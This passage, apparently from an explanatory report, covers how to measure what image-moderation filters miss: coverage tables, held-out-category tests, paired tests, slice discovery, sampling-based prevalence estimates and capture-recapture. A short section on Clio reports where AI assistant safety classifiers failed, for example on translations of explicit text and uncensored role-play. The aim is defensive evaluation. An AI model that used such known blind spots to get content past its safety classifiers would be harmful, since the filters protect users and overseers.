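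Rarity does not explain all of these gaps. Metal hardware appeared in only 11 percent of the abnormal bone and joint images and was easy to detect, while degenerative disease appeared in 43 percent and was hard to detect. Its signs are subtle, and the original labels marked only 60 percent of the cases as abnormal. The training images presumably included every subgroup in the table, so a classifier could do worse on a category with no training examples than on any of these subgroups.

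Reading through the errors, as the radiologist did, takes little effort and often works. In the invented test above, the filter misses about 47 images, 18 of them drownings, and a reviewer would probably spot that pattern within minutes. The method fails if the test set has no drownings or labels them harmless. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues add that it depends on the reviewer recognising the pattern and can overlook very rare subgroups.

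*Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* asks developers to identify relevant subsets of the test data and score each one separately. This requires records of which images belong to which subset. But *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically relevant failures do not always match the records developers have. Similarly, a platform may know the date, country and file type of every upload, but none of these would show which images depict drownings.

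### Coverage tables

A coverage table compares each clause of a policy with the filter's outputs, training examples and test examples. An evaluator can draw one up before scoring any images. The figures here are invented, and the gaps are in bold.

| Clause | Filter has an output | Training images | Test images | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fights | Yes | 12,000 | 600 | 0.97 |
| Shootings | Yes | 9,000 | 380 | 0.97 |
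| Drowning a person | Yes | **0** | 20 | 0.10 |
| Strangling | Yes | 40 | **0** | **Unknown** |
| Harm shown across several pictures | **No** | **0** | **0** | **Unknown** |

The evaluator has to divide the policy finely enough for gaps to appear, because a table with a single row for "violence" would show 21,040 training images and no gaps. The gaps also require different fixes. The developer needs training pictures of drownings and test pictures of strangling, while the category in the last row requires a different kind of filter.

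Lv, Cui and colleagues studied harm of that last kind in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026). In one example, three pictures show scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. Each is acceptable alone, but together they suggest a suicide by overdose, so a test set of separately labelled pictures cannot contain this harm. When the researchers joined each such set into one composite image, OpenAI's moderation model flagged 16 percent of the composites, and three other commercial services flagged between 10 and 30 percent.

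The column for outputs is often the easiest to fill in. *T2Vs Meet VLMs* (2024) matched each detector's labels to a common definition of harm in order to compare the detectors. One detector, HOD, has six labels, which are alcohol, insulting gestures, blood, cigarettes, guns and knives, so it has no output for a drowning. All six counted as harmful, compared with four of NudeNet's 18 labels and 42 of the 125 labels used by the commercial service Hive AI.

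Test scores can reveal gaps that documentation leaves unclear. Xu and colleagues found that Microsoft's Azure service had an accuracy of 0.883 on sexual pictures and 0.611 on violence, but 0.000 on weapons, gunmen and cigarettes. They attribute such zeros to a lack of training on those harms. A service would also score zero if it had no output for a category, and a customer can check for that first.

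Large counts can be misleading because they don't show how many distinct kinds of harm they cover. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), for example, lists 528,916 labelled judgements on users' requests, of which 14,553 concern physical harm and 3,103 radicalisation. The project does separate the 15 harm labels that its model predicts from 55 finer classes used to collect images. Other developers could do the same and report test results separately for each finer class, even if their filter has only a few outputs.

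Assigning images to rows takes judgement. *A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (2025) found that prompts in its rarer harm categories usually belonged in several categories at once. A row that looks empty may therefore have examples filed under another heading, so an evaluator should search for them before declaring a gap.

A coverage table misses any harm its author did not think of, so it helps to add rows from other people's lists. *FVH-Bench* (2026), which tests image generators on harms that are not overt, includes fabricated evidence, simulated interfaces and imitations of authority, which a list built around violence and nudity would omit. Users can supply rows too. Rastogi and colleagues gave participants an "other harm" category, and ShieldGemma 2 marked as safe 51 percent of the pictures they reported under it. The model's categories also generally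 agreed poorly with the participants' categories, so the table should record which output flagged a picture, as well as whether any did.

A filter can recognise a category whose training cell is empty, as the dog attack showed, and can still rely on a shortcut when the cell is full.

### The held-out-category test

A developer can test how a filter handles an unfamiliar kind of harm by removing a known kind from the training data and treating it as new. The procedure has six steps.

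1. List the subtypes of harm in the collection, preferably from a coverage table.
2. Remove one subtype, such as drownings, from the training images and from the images used to tune the filter.
3. Retrain the filter.
4. Set the threshold without using the removed subtype, for instance at the score that flags 1 percent of harmless images.
5. Measure recall on the removed subtype, and compare it with the recall of a second filter that did train on that subtype.
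6. Put the subtype back and repeat the test with the next one.

The two filters should have the same number of harmful training images and the same rate of false alarms. Otherwise the difference might come from the size of the training set or from a more lenient threshold. Training also involves chance, so each result should be an average over several runs. Invented results might look like this:

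| Subtype | Recall after training on it | Recall after removing it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal attacks | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| Strangling | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Drownings | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Poisonings | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.03 |

Comparing the two filters shows that training examples of drownings would mostly fix the failure to recognise them, while examples of poisonings would hardly help, perhaps because a photograph of someone drinking from a cup doesn't show what is in it. Without the second filter, the two failures would look similar. Audits of finished filters, such as UnsafeBench, cannot show which failures training examples would fix.

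The average recall on removed subtypes, 0.41 here, is a rough estimate of the filter's recall on the next new kind of harm. It can easily be too high, because people had already recognised and collected every subtype on the list, and a new kind may have less in common with the rest.

Tests of moderation models have begun to use parts of this procedure. Lv and colleagues reserved some harm categories for evaluation and used them to test their own model, MiShield, and several general models. MiShield had the highest accuracy overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 had a higher F1 score on the harmful sets. Comparing MiShield with a second version trained on the reserved categories would measure how much the missing examples lowered its performance.

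In *AnimalFarm*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) left a character out of the training data instead of a type of harm. They studied hateful pictures that put animals in place of people, a device familiar from Nazi propaganda. They fine-tuned a vision-language model on pictures of cats, rabbits, foxes and pigs, then tested it on those characters and on Labubu, a collectible toy. The model detected 96.6 percent of the hateful Labubu pictures, compared with at most 98.2 percent for any of the other characters.

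That is a good result on a fairly easy test. The training pictures already included hateful stereotypes, though in different scenes. Labubu also looks more human than the animals do, and four of the five existing detectors in the study had their highest recall on it. Withholding cats would have been a harder test, since three of the five did worst on them.

A held-out test needs harms that are missing from the training data, and new category names alone do not provide them. *Shieldstral* (2026) evaluates a model on categories that differ from its training categories in name, scope and detail. For example, it splits a single training category for crime into property crime, cybercrime and drug crime. This can expose a model that has memorised its labels, but the harms are similar to those in the training data, so a model can pass without being tested on a new kind of harm.

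### How removed categories leak back into training

Near-duplicates are the simplest source of leakage. If one frame of a video is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the filter can score well by remembering the scene. *More slices, less truth*, a study of heart scans, notes that published tests on randomly chosen images usually report accuracy above 95 percent, while those that use different patients for training and testing report 60 to 90 percent. The studies differ in other ways too, so leakage may not account for the whole gap. Chu and colleagues avoided such leakage by keeping all pictures derived from one scene in the same set.

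Wrong or incomplete labels can also cause leakage in a held-out-category test. Some pictures of drownings may be labelled "fights" or "accidents", so they stay in the collection when the developer removes the pictures labelled as drownings. The filter then trains on them, and the test overstates its recall. Others may be labelled harmless, which trains the filter to treat drownings as safe, and the test then understates its recall. Searching the collection for pictures that look like the removed ones, whatever their labels, reduces both errors.

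Pretraining is harder to control, since the pretraining data may already include the removed subtype. If the developer will always build on the same pretrained network, the test still fairly measures how the filter handles drownings without labelled examples. But it overestimates how well the filter will recognise a harm that first appears next year, because the pretraining data will not include that harm.

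An evaluator who needs that forecast can train a network from random weights, which loses some accuracy, or use one whose pretraining data are public and search the data for the category. The evaluator can also test a category that became common only after the pretraining data were collected. Labubu may be one. When Chu and colleagues prompted image generators for a Labubu, some produced other things, such as Labrador dogs, though this does not prove that the detector Chu and colleagues used was never trained on images of one.

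### When the evaluator cannot retrain the filter

Customers of a commercial service cannot remove anything from its training data, but they can run the held-out test on a stand-in, such as a public image network with a last layer trained on their own labelled pictures. Retraining that layer takes little compute, and the test shows which subtypes are hard to recognise when the layer is trained only on the others. The results apply to the commercial filter only to the extent that it resembles the stand-in.

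They can also score the finished filter on pictures of each subtype. A low score shows that the filter misses a subtype but not why, so the test also needs familiar pictures for comparison. Chu and colleagues first ran seven detectors on the 30 original hateful pictures, which showed people. Two commercial moderation services flagged none, so the researchers left them out of the main test. If the researchers had tested only the animal versions, a score of zero would have looked like a specific weakness with animals.

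### Paired tests

A paired test compares two versions of a picture that differ in one respect and should get the same verdict. Chu and colleagues used image generators to replace the people in hateful pictures with animals while keeping the scene. They also generated animal pictures from written descriptions of hateful scenes. The two methods produced 4,370 pictures that human annotators confirmed as hateful.

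| Detector | Recall on hateful pictures with non-human characters |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 67.7% |
| Q16 | 57.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.5% |
| LlavaGuard | 28.0% |

All five classifiers missed 10.4 percent of the pictures. In one matched pair, Q16's score for hatefulness fell from 0.734 for a person to 0.342 for a cat, and in another, LlavaGuard's fell from 0.881 to 0.377. The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate failures, so the pairs don't show how often such drops occur.

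To measure that, an evaluator counts the verdicts that change. In an invented test of 100 pairs, a filter flags both versions in 55 pairs, only the original in 30, only the edited version in 5, and neither in 10. Recall falls from 85 percent on the originals to 60 percent on the edited versions. If the edit made no difference, the 35 changed verdicts should split about evenly between the two directions. The filter would then flag only the original in 30 or more of those 35 pairs about once in 90,000 tests.

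A generated edit of a harmful picture may no longer be harmful. Human annotators judged 89.1 percent of the edited pictures in the study hateful, and only 80.7 percent of those from the worst generator. If nobody had checked the set, a perfect detector would have seemed to miss about 11 percent of the harmful pictures. The annotators had seen the human versions for context, though, so they may have recognised a meaning that a stranger would overlook.

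The generator may also fail to make the requested change. Gemini 2.5 Flash drew human or human-like figures in about half of its Labubu edits. Every edited picture may carry faint traces of the generator, and these traces alone could affect the filter's verdict. Evaluators can check for this with an edit that should not change the verdict, such as replacing one person with another.

A filter should not guide the editing of the pictures used to test it. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) examined edits that a classifier had steered towards a different category. The edits usually changed that classifier's output, but other classifiers, used as independent checks, mostly recognised the intended category in well under half of the pictures. *LANCE* (2023) uses a safer method, in which a language model changes a description of the picture and an image editor then changes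 the picture to match.

Chu and colleagues also replaced the non-human characters with people in written descriptions of the pictures, which avoids image artefacts. One model described each picture, a second made the replacement, and a third judged the text. The replacement step raised the share of hateful pictures caught from 69.2 to 92.7 percent, and with it the system flagged only 3 of 3,650 harmless pictures. The original descriptions and the judging model were the same in both tests, so this is good evidence that the non-human characters caused many of the misses. However, the harmless pictures were mostly everyday scenes, and harder ones might have produced more false alarms.

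Image pairs with opposite labels would also expose a filter that flags every dark alley. Such a filter would pass a test in which both versions of each alley are violent. Piao and colleagues made a safe and an unsafe version of each picture, but their benchmark has only 62 pairs.

Paired tests can show that a filter depends on style, setting or the kind of character shown, but only if the testers thought to vary that feature. They are less effective at finding new kinds of harm, because the image editor may be unable to draw them or may refuse. In the study, GPT Image 2 returned a picture for only 74.7 percent of the requested edits, and any picture that a generator refuses to make is missing from the test.

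### Slice discovery

Slice discovery searches a labelled test set for groups of similar images on which a model does badly. Unlike a coverage table, it needs no list of subtypes. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a three-stage method. It uses CLIP to turn each image into a vector, then fits a statistical model that groups images with similar vectors, the same correct label and the same prediction from the classifier. To describe each group, it subtracts the average vector of the group's most common class from the group's average vector and finds the phrase whose text vector best matches the result.

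In the invented test set, the method might group the 18 missed drownings because they look alike and are all labelled "harmful" but classified as "safe" by the filter. It might then describe the group as "person under water". The method needs only verdicts from the filter, so customers of a commercial service can use it too.

The researchers tested Domino on 1,235 cases with a known weak group, drawn from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found the group in 36 percent of cases, while earlier methods found it in at most 23 percent. A search that finds no weak groups is therefore little evidence that a filter has none. For rare groups in photographs, the first name Domino suggested for the group was correct in 34.7 percent of cases.

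With real trained classifiers, CLIP's vectors led to the right images considerably more often than vectors from the classifier under test. This makes sense because a filter that never learned to tell drownings from swimming lessons will not place them in separate groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) similarly objects to clustering a model's vectors because training makes networks ignore variation irrelevant to their task.

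Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had mixed results with simple clustering of their classifiers' own features. For collapsed lungs, chest drains appeared in 17 percent of the images in a high-error cluster and 84 percent of those in a low-error cluster. For bones and joints, metal hardware appeared in 29 percent of the images in one cluster and 26 percent in the other, so the clusters did not reveal that subgroup.

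Later methods change how the groups are formed. *CASPER* (2026) describes several, including SliceTeller, which looks for frequent combinations in predictions and image records. Another, LADDER, retrieves sentences that point to attributes linked to errors, then groups the images that lack those attributes. LADDER could suit cases like the missing chest drain. *CB-SLICE* (2026) scores such methods by counting how many of the ten images that best fit a discovered group belong to a known weak group, so a high score doesn't mean that the method has found the whole group.

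None of these changes helps with a category that is absent from the test set. *GH-ESD* (2025) gives the usual definition, in which a group S counts as an error slice if

average error in S − average error in the whole test set > τ

where τ is a chosen margin. S consists of images from the test set, so without drownings in the set there is no such group to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues also assume that training and test images come from the same distribution, which rules out an unseen category by definition. They warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security. Running slice discovery on pictures from a different source than the training set, such as user reports, gives it a better chance of finding something new.

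### How many images a test needs

A filter that catches every drowning in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent images is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence makes this chance 0.05:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a filter misses none of 300 test images, its miss rate is below about 1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is 3 divided by the number of images, where the 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up.

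| Images tested, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

If the filter misses one image, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 percent for 300 images. Each limit covers only one subtype, so 300 pictures of fights provide no assurance about drownings. With 20 subtypes, a developer who wants 95 percent confidence in all 20 limits together needs to use about 6/n for each, which doubles the number of images needed for the same limit to 600 per subtype.

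The images must also be independent. The 3,495 hateful test pictures that Chu and colleagues used came from 52 scenes, or about 67 pictures per scene. If a detector treated all pictures of a scene alike, the test would be worth only 52 independent images. With a correlation of 0.1 between verdicts on the same scene, it would be worth about

3,495 / (1 + 66 × 0.1) ≈ 460

More versions of the same scenes would therefore add little. The limit also holds only for the source of the test images, as with the staged attack videos.

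For some harms, testers cannot collect 300 suitable images because such images are rare or the law restricts them, but a small test can still expose a serious failure. A filter with 90 percent recall would miss five or more images of ten independent drownings only about once in 600 tests, so ten pictures are enough to show that a filter is far below that standard.

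## Estimating what a filter in use is missing

Tests before launch cover only the kinds of harm that the testers thought of and could find pictures of. Once the filter is running, the harmful pictures it misses are among the millions it has passed, which nobody has labelled. To estimate how many it misses, a service has to examine some of those pictures or compare the filter with another way of finding harm.

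### Figures that leave out the misses

Platforms often publish a proactive detection rate:

proactive rate = items the software found first / all items removed

Facebook (2021) reported that its proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6 percent to over 97 percent. This rate leaves out harmful posts that neither the software nor a user noticed. Suppose a service removes 1,000 violent pictures, 970 of which its filter found first, while 500 pictures of drownings stay online unreported. The proactive rate is 97 percent, but the filter's recall is 970 / 1,500, or 65 percent. With 5,000 unreported drownings, recall would be 16 percent and the proactive rate would still be 97 percent. The proactive rate would rise if users stopped reporting posts.

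Facebook raised the same objection, writing that the rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta still publishes similar figures. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that the company removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92 percent before anyone reported them.

Checking flagged items doesn't reveal misses either. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes a metric that samples content the company has acted on and estimates how much of it broke the rules. Appeals against removals also cover only content the company has acted on, so neither source will include a drowning that the filter let through.

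User reports uncover some of the content a filter misses. But in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) point out that people under-report many harms, and that some users do not report content they were looking for. At Pinterest, the image-sharing platform where the researchers work, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the amount of harmful content people saw.

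Facebook's preferred measure is prevalence, the share of all views that are views of violating content. Meta estimates it by sampling views and having people label what was on the screen. Because the samples come from what people saw, not from what the filter flagged, the estimate includes violating content that the filter missed. In late 2025, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20 percent of views to 0.15–0.16 percent.

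Prevalence still does not measure recall. It also includes views of content that Meta removed too late, although Facebook (2019) wrote that in some cases content nobody detects or reports is the bigger reason people see harm. It depends, too, on how much harmful material people upload and how popular that material becomes. A single figure for all graphic violence could fall while views of drownings rose. For rare violations, Meta can often give only an upper limit. The figures exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram.

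Prevalence estimates also depend on how reviewers label content. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 percent in the same period, and Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work.

### Sampling what the filter passed

To measure misses directly, a service can have people label a random sample of the pictures its filter passed. Suppose a filter passes 10 million pictures in a month, and reviewers find no harmful ones in a random sample of 3,000. By the 3/n rule, the harmful share could still be as high as 3 / 3,000, or 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence, which would be about 10,000 harmful pictures.

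If the filter correctly flagged 9,000 harmful pictures that month, its recall could be anywhere from 47 percent (9,000 / 19,000) to 100 percent. To lower the limit to 1,000 missed pictures, reviewers would have to look at 30,000 pictures and again find no harmful ones. At ten seconds each, that would take about 83 hours.

A small random sample will usually contain no examples of a rare harm. If the 10 million pictures included 1,000 drownings, a sample of 3,000 would have a 26 percent chance of containing at least one. The sample can rule out a very large number of misses, but it is a slow way to find out what the missed pictures look like.

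### Sampling more heavily where harm is likely

Stratified sampling divides the passed pictures into groups and samples some groups more heavily than others. Meta does this for certain violations. If people view a violation more often in Groups than in the main feed, for example, it samples views in Groups at a higher rate. To correct for the unequal rates, each harmful picture in the sample has to stand for the right number of pictures outside it. The estimated number of misses is

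M = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if sampled picture i is harmful and 0 if not, and πᵢ is the chance that the picture had of entering the sample. A picture with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 pictures.

Suppose the service groups its 10 million passed pictures by the filter's score and uses most of its 3,000 reviews on pictures with higher scores.

| Filter score | Pictures passed | Reviewed | Harmful pictures found | Each one counts as | Estimated misses |
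|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 200,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Below 0.1 | 9,800,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 9,800 | 0 |

The service now has a good estimate of its near misses. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have included only about 60 pictures from the higher group, of which probably one or two would have been harmful. But the service knows less than before about silent misses. Finding no harmful pictures among 1,000 low-scoring ones is compatible with up to 29,400 in that group, about three times the limit from the simple random sample. A single picture of a drowning among those 1,000 would have raised the total estimate from 4,000 to 13,800.

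Importance sampling gives each picture its own chance of selection. Pinterest's system draws a new sample every day and gives each item a weight of

w = C · (s^γ + ε)

where C is the number of views that day, s is a risk score from the platform's safety models, and γ sets how much the score matters. The small constant ε ensures that every item has some chance of selection. An item's probability p in each draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, and the estimated prevalence is

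Σ (C · y / p) / Σ (C / p)

with both sums taken over the sample. In three policy areas, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 compared with sampling by views alone.

Putting too much weight on the score can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that raising γ, which controls this weight, from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46 percent. Raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1, because a few items with very low chances of selection then dominated the estimate.

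The method is weakest for silent misses. With γ at 1, Pinterest's usual setting, a picture that scores 0.5 enters the sample about 100 times as often as an equally popular picture of a drowning that scores 0.005. The constant ε hardly helps, since Dobi and colleagues recommend setting it below the lowest score they observe. The weighting still makes the estimate right on average, but on most days the sample would contain no pictures of drownings and the estimate would be too low. On the rare day when one appeared, the estimate would jump.

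The simulation provides little evidence about this problem because its violating items scored 0.8 on average and its harmless ones 0.2, so few violating items were silent misses. When the researchers made the scores worse at separating the two groups, the estimates stayed correct on average, but the confidence interval widened by up to 63 percent.

A service can reduce this problem by reserving some of its reviews for a uniform random sample. If it reserved 1,500 of the 3,000 reviews and found no misses in the sample, it could set an upper limit of 20,000 on the total number of misses. It could use the other 1,500 reviews for pictures chosen by something other than the filter's score, such as novelty alarms or a second model.

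### Errors in the labels

Pinterest can sample daily because a multimodal language model applies the labels, at about 5 percent of the cost of human review. If the model correctly identifies a share r of violating items and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true prevalence θ produces a measured prevalence of

r · θ + f · (1 − θ)

If θ is 0.1 percent, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1 percent, the measured figure is 0.19 percent, nearly double the true one. When violations are rare, false alarms therefore distort the total more than misses do, and Dobi and colleagues tune their prompts mainly to reduce false alarms.

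An unseen category produces the opposite error. If the labelling model does not recognise drownings, r is 0 for them, and even a well-drawn sample will appear to contain none. Correcting the total with an average r measured on familiar violations would not account for the missed drownings. Pinterest also sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers, who could notice the gap if their part included a drowning.

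### Comparing two ways of finding harm

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count wild animals, estimates the number of undiscovered items from the overlap between two searches. If n₁ harmful pictures turn up in one search, n₂ in the other and m in both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ · n₂ / m

Suppose a filter flags 900 harmful pictures, users report 200, and 150 are on both lists. The filter found 150 of the 200 reported pictures, which suggests a recall of 75 percent. If it also found 75 percent of all harmful pictures, there must be 900 / 0.75 = 1,200. The two lists contain 900 + 200 − 150 = 950 different pictures, so 250 of the estimated 1,200 would be on neither.

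The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that users are as likely to report a picture the filter passes as one it flags. This assumption fails when the filter and the users tend to miss the same kinds of picture. In the next example, the two are independent within each kind of harm, but both miss a larger share of the second kind.

| Kind of harm | True number | Flagged by filter | Reported by users | Both |
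|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible injuries | 1,000 | 880 | 170 | 149.6 |
| No visible injuries | 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 0.6 |
| All | 2,000 | 900 | 200 | about 150 |

The service would see the same three counts as before and again estimate 1,200 harmful pictures. There are actually 2,000, and 1,050 of them were on neither list. Both searches mostly found visible injuries, so their overlap is large and makes them look more thorough than they are. A separate calculation for each kind of harm would be correct if the counts equalled their expected values, but where the expected overlap is only 0.6 pictures, the actual overlap would often be zero and the service would have to divide by it. If neither search found any pictures of one kind of harm, the estimate would be the same however many of them there were.

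The estimate can also be too high. If the filter blocks pictures at upload, users cannot see or report them, so the overlap shrinks for a reason unrelated to recall. The comparison works only if flagged pictures stay visible for a while or the second search also covers blocked pictures. A random sample of all uploads is the best second search because chance alone selects the pictures, but the sample has to be very large when the harm is rare.

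### Looking for groups of misses

Another approach is to look for groups of content that a second model flags as worrying but the filter passes. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) did this with text at Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. Their system summarises conversations with Claude, turns the summaries into vectors, groups similar ones and describes each group.

To check Anthropic's safety classifiers, researchers had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation in a random sample was, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, so the researchers concentrated on groups where the measures differed. The classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged 60 percent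 of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31 percent in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also raised false alarms, including on requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters.

These percentages are not exactly recall, because some conversations in a worrying group may be harmless. The researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so the comparison would not reveal anything that both the model and the classifiers missed. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent and is not useful for finding rare ones, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio is fairly cheap, at about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

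The same comparison should work for images. A service could turn passed and flagged pictures into CLIP vectors, group them, and ask a vision-language model to rate a few from each group. A moderator should then check any group of pool pictures with high ratings and almost no flags. Pinterest's system already has one necessary part, a model that labels pictures independently of the filter. Pinterest's published breakdowns use features such as where on the site people saw an item, their country and the item's age, none of which would put the drownings in one group.

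### What regulators require

British regulators are moving faster to require detection than to require estimates of what it misses. Accounts of Ofcom's November 2026 measures by LBC and the Society for Computers & Law describe duties to search for unknown child abuse images and to ban users who share them, but neither mentions a duty to estimate how many such images the tools miss.

A related part of the law does address accuracy. Under it, Ofcom could require a platform to use accredited technology against terrorism and child abuse content. In May 2026 Ofcom advised the government on minimum standards of accuracy for such tools. It favoured accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). An audit of a developer's own tests would reveal an unseen category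 only if the auditors asked which kinds of image the tests included.

The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* warns that higher recall typically brings more false alarms. A useful standard would therefore specify recall for each kind of harm at a stated rate of false alarms.

Dobi and colleagues write that under European Union transparency rules such as the Digital Services Act, platforms are increasingly expected to measure what users were exposed to. Measuring exposure comes closer to counting misses than a proactive rate does, but it has the same limits as prevalence. Meta plans to use AI tools in its prevalence measurements, starting with its next reports. If those tools resemble the ones that enforce its rules, both may miss the same content.

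### After a confirmed miss

When a moderator finds an image of a drowning that the filter passed, the service should first work out why, because an image that scored just below the threshold needs a different fix from one that scored 0.02. At Pinterest, specialists examine widely viewed violations that recur in the daily samples. They decide whether each one reflects an unclear policy, a new threat or a mistake by the labelling model. Unclear policies and new threats lead to changes in policy or enforcement.

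If the problem is a new kind of harm, such as drowning, moderators should give it its own label, so that it isn't counted under "violence", and then search the pictures the filter passed for more examples. Hash matching finds copies of the first picture, and a search for similar CLIP vectors can find other drownings. Because this search favours pictures that resemble the first one, it may find 40 drownings in swimming pools and none in rivers or bathtubs, so text searches and user reports are also useful.

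Some of the new pictures go into the training set, together with harmless lookalikes such as pictures of swimming lessons and baptisms. The rest go into a test set, and all the pictures from one incident go into the same set. Until the retrained filter is ready, a vision-language model given a written rule about drownings may catch some drowning pictures.

The service must then retest the old categories, because retraining can lower recall on them. Suppose uploads include 950 pictures of familiar violence and 50 of drownings. Retraining raises recall on drownings from 10 to 80 percent, so the filter catches 35 more of them. If recall on familiar violence falls by 4 percentage points, the filter misses 38 more of those pictures, and its total misses rise by three. Once a version passes these tests, the service can run it over stored pictures that the old filter let through.

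All of this work requires somebody to look at users' pictures. Reviewers of a uniform random sample see mostly harmless private photographs, and weighting the sample towards risk replaces some of those with violence and abuse. Pinterest reduces how much people have to see by having the model do most of the labelling, and the trained staff who check its work have safeguards for their wellbeing. The model receives the content and its metadata but not users' identities. Pinterest restricts access to the samples, limits how long it keeps them, and does not use the labels to act against individual users or posts.

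Investigating a miss can require more intrusive access. For ordinary research, Clio discards groups from too few accounts and removes descriptions containing private information. Anthropic turns off both protections when it uses Clio for safety work, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts.
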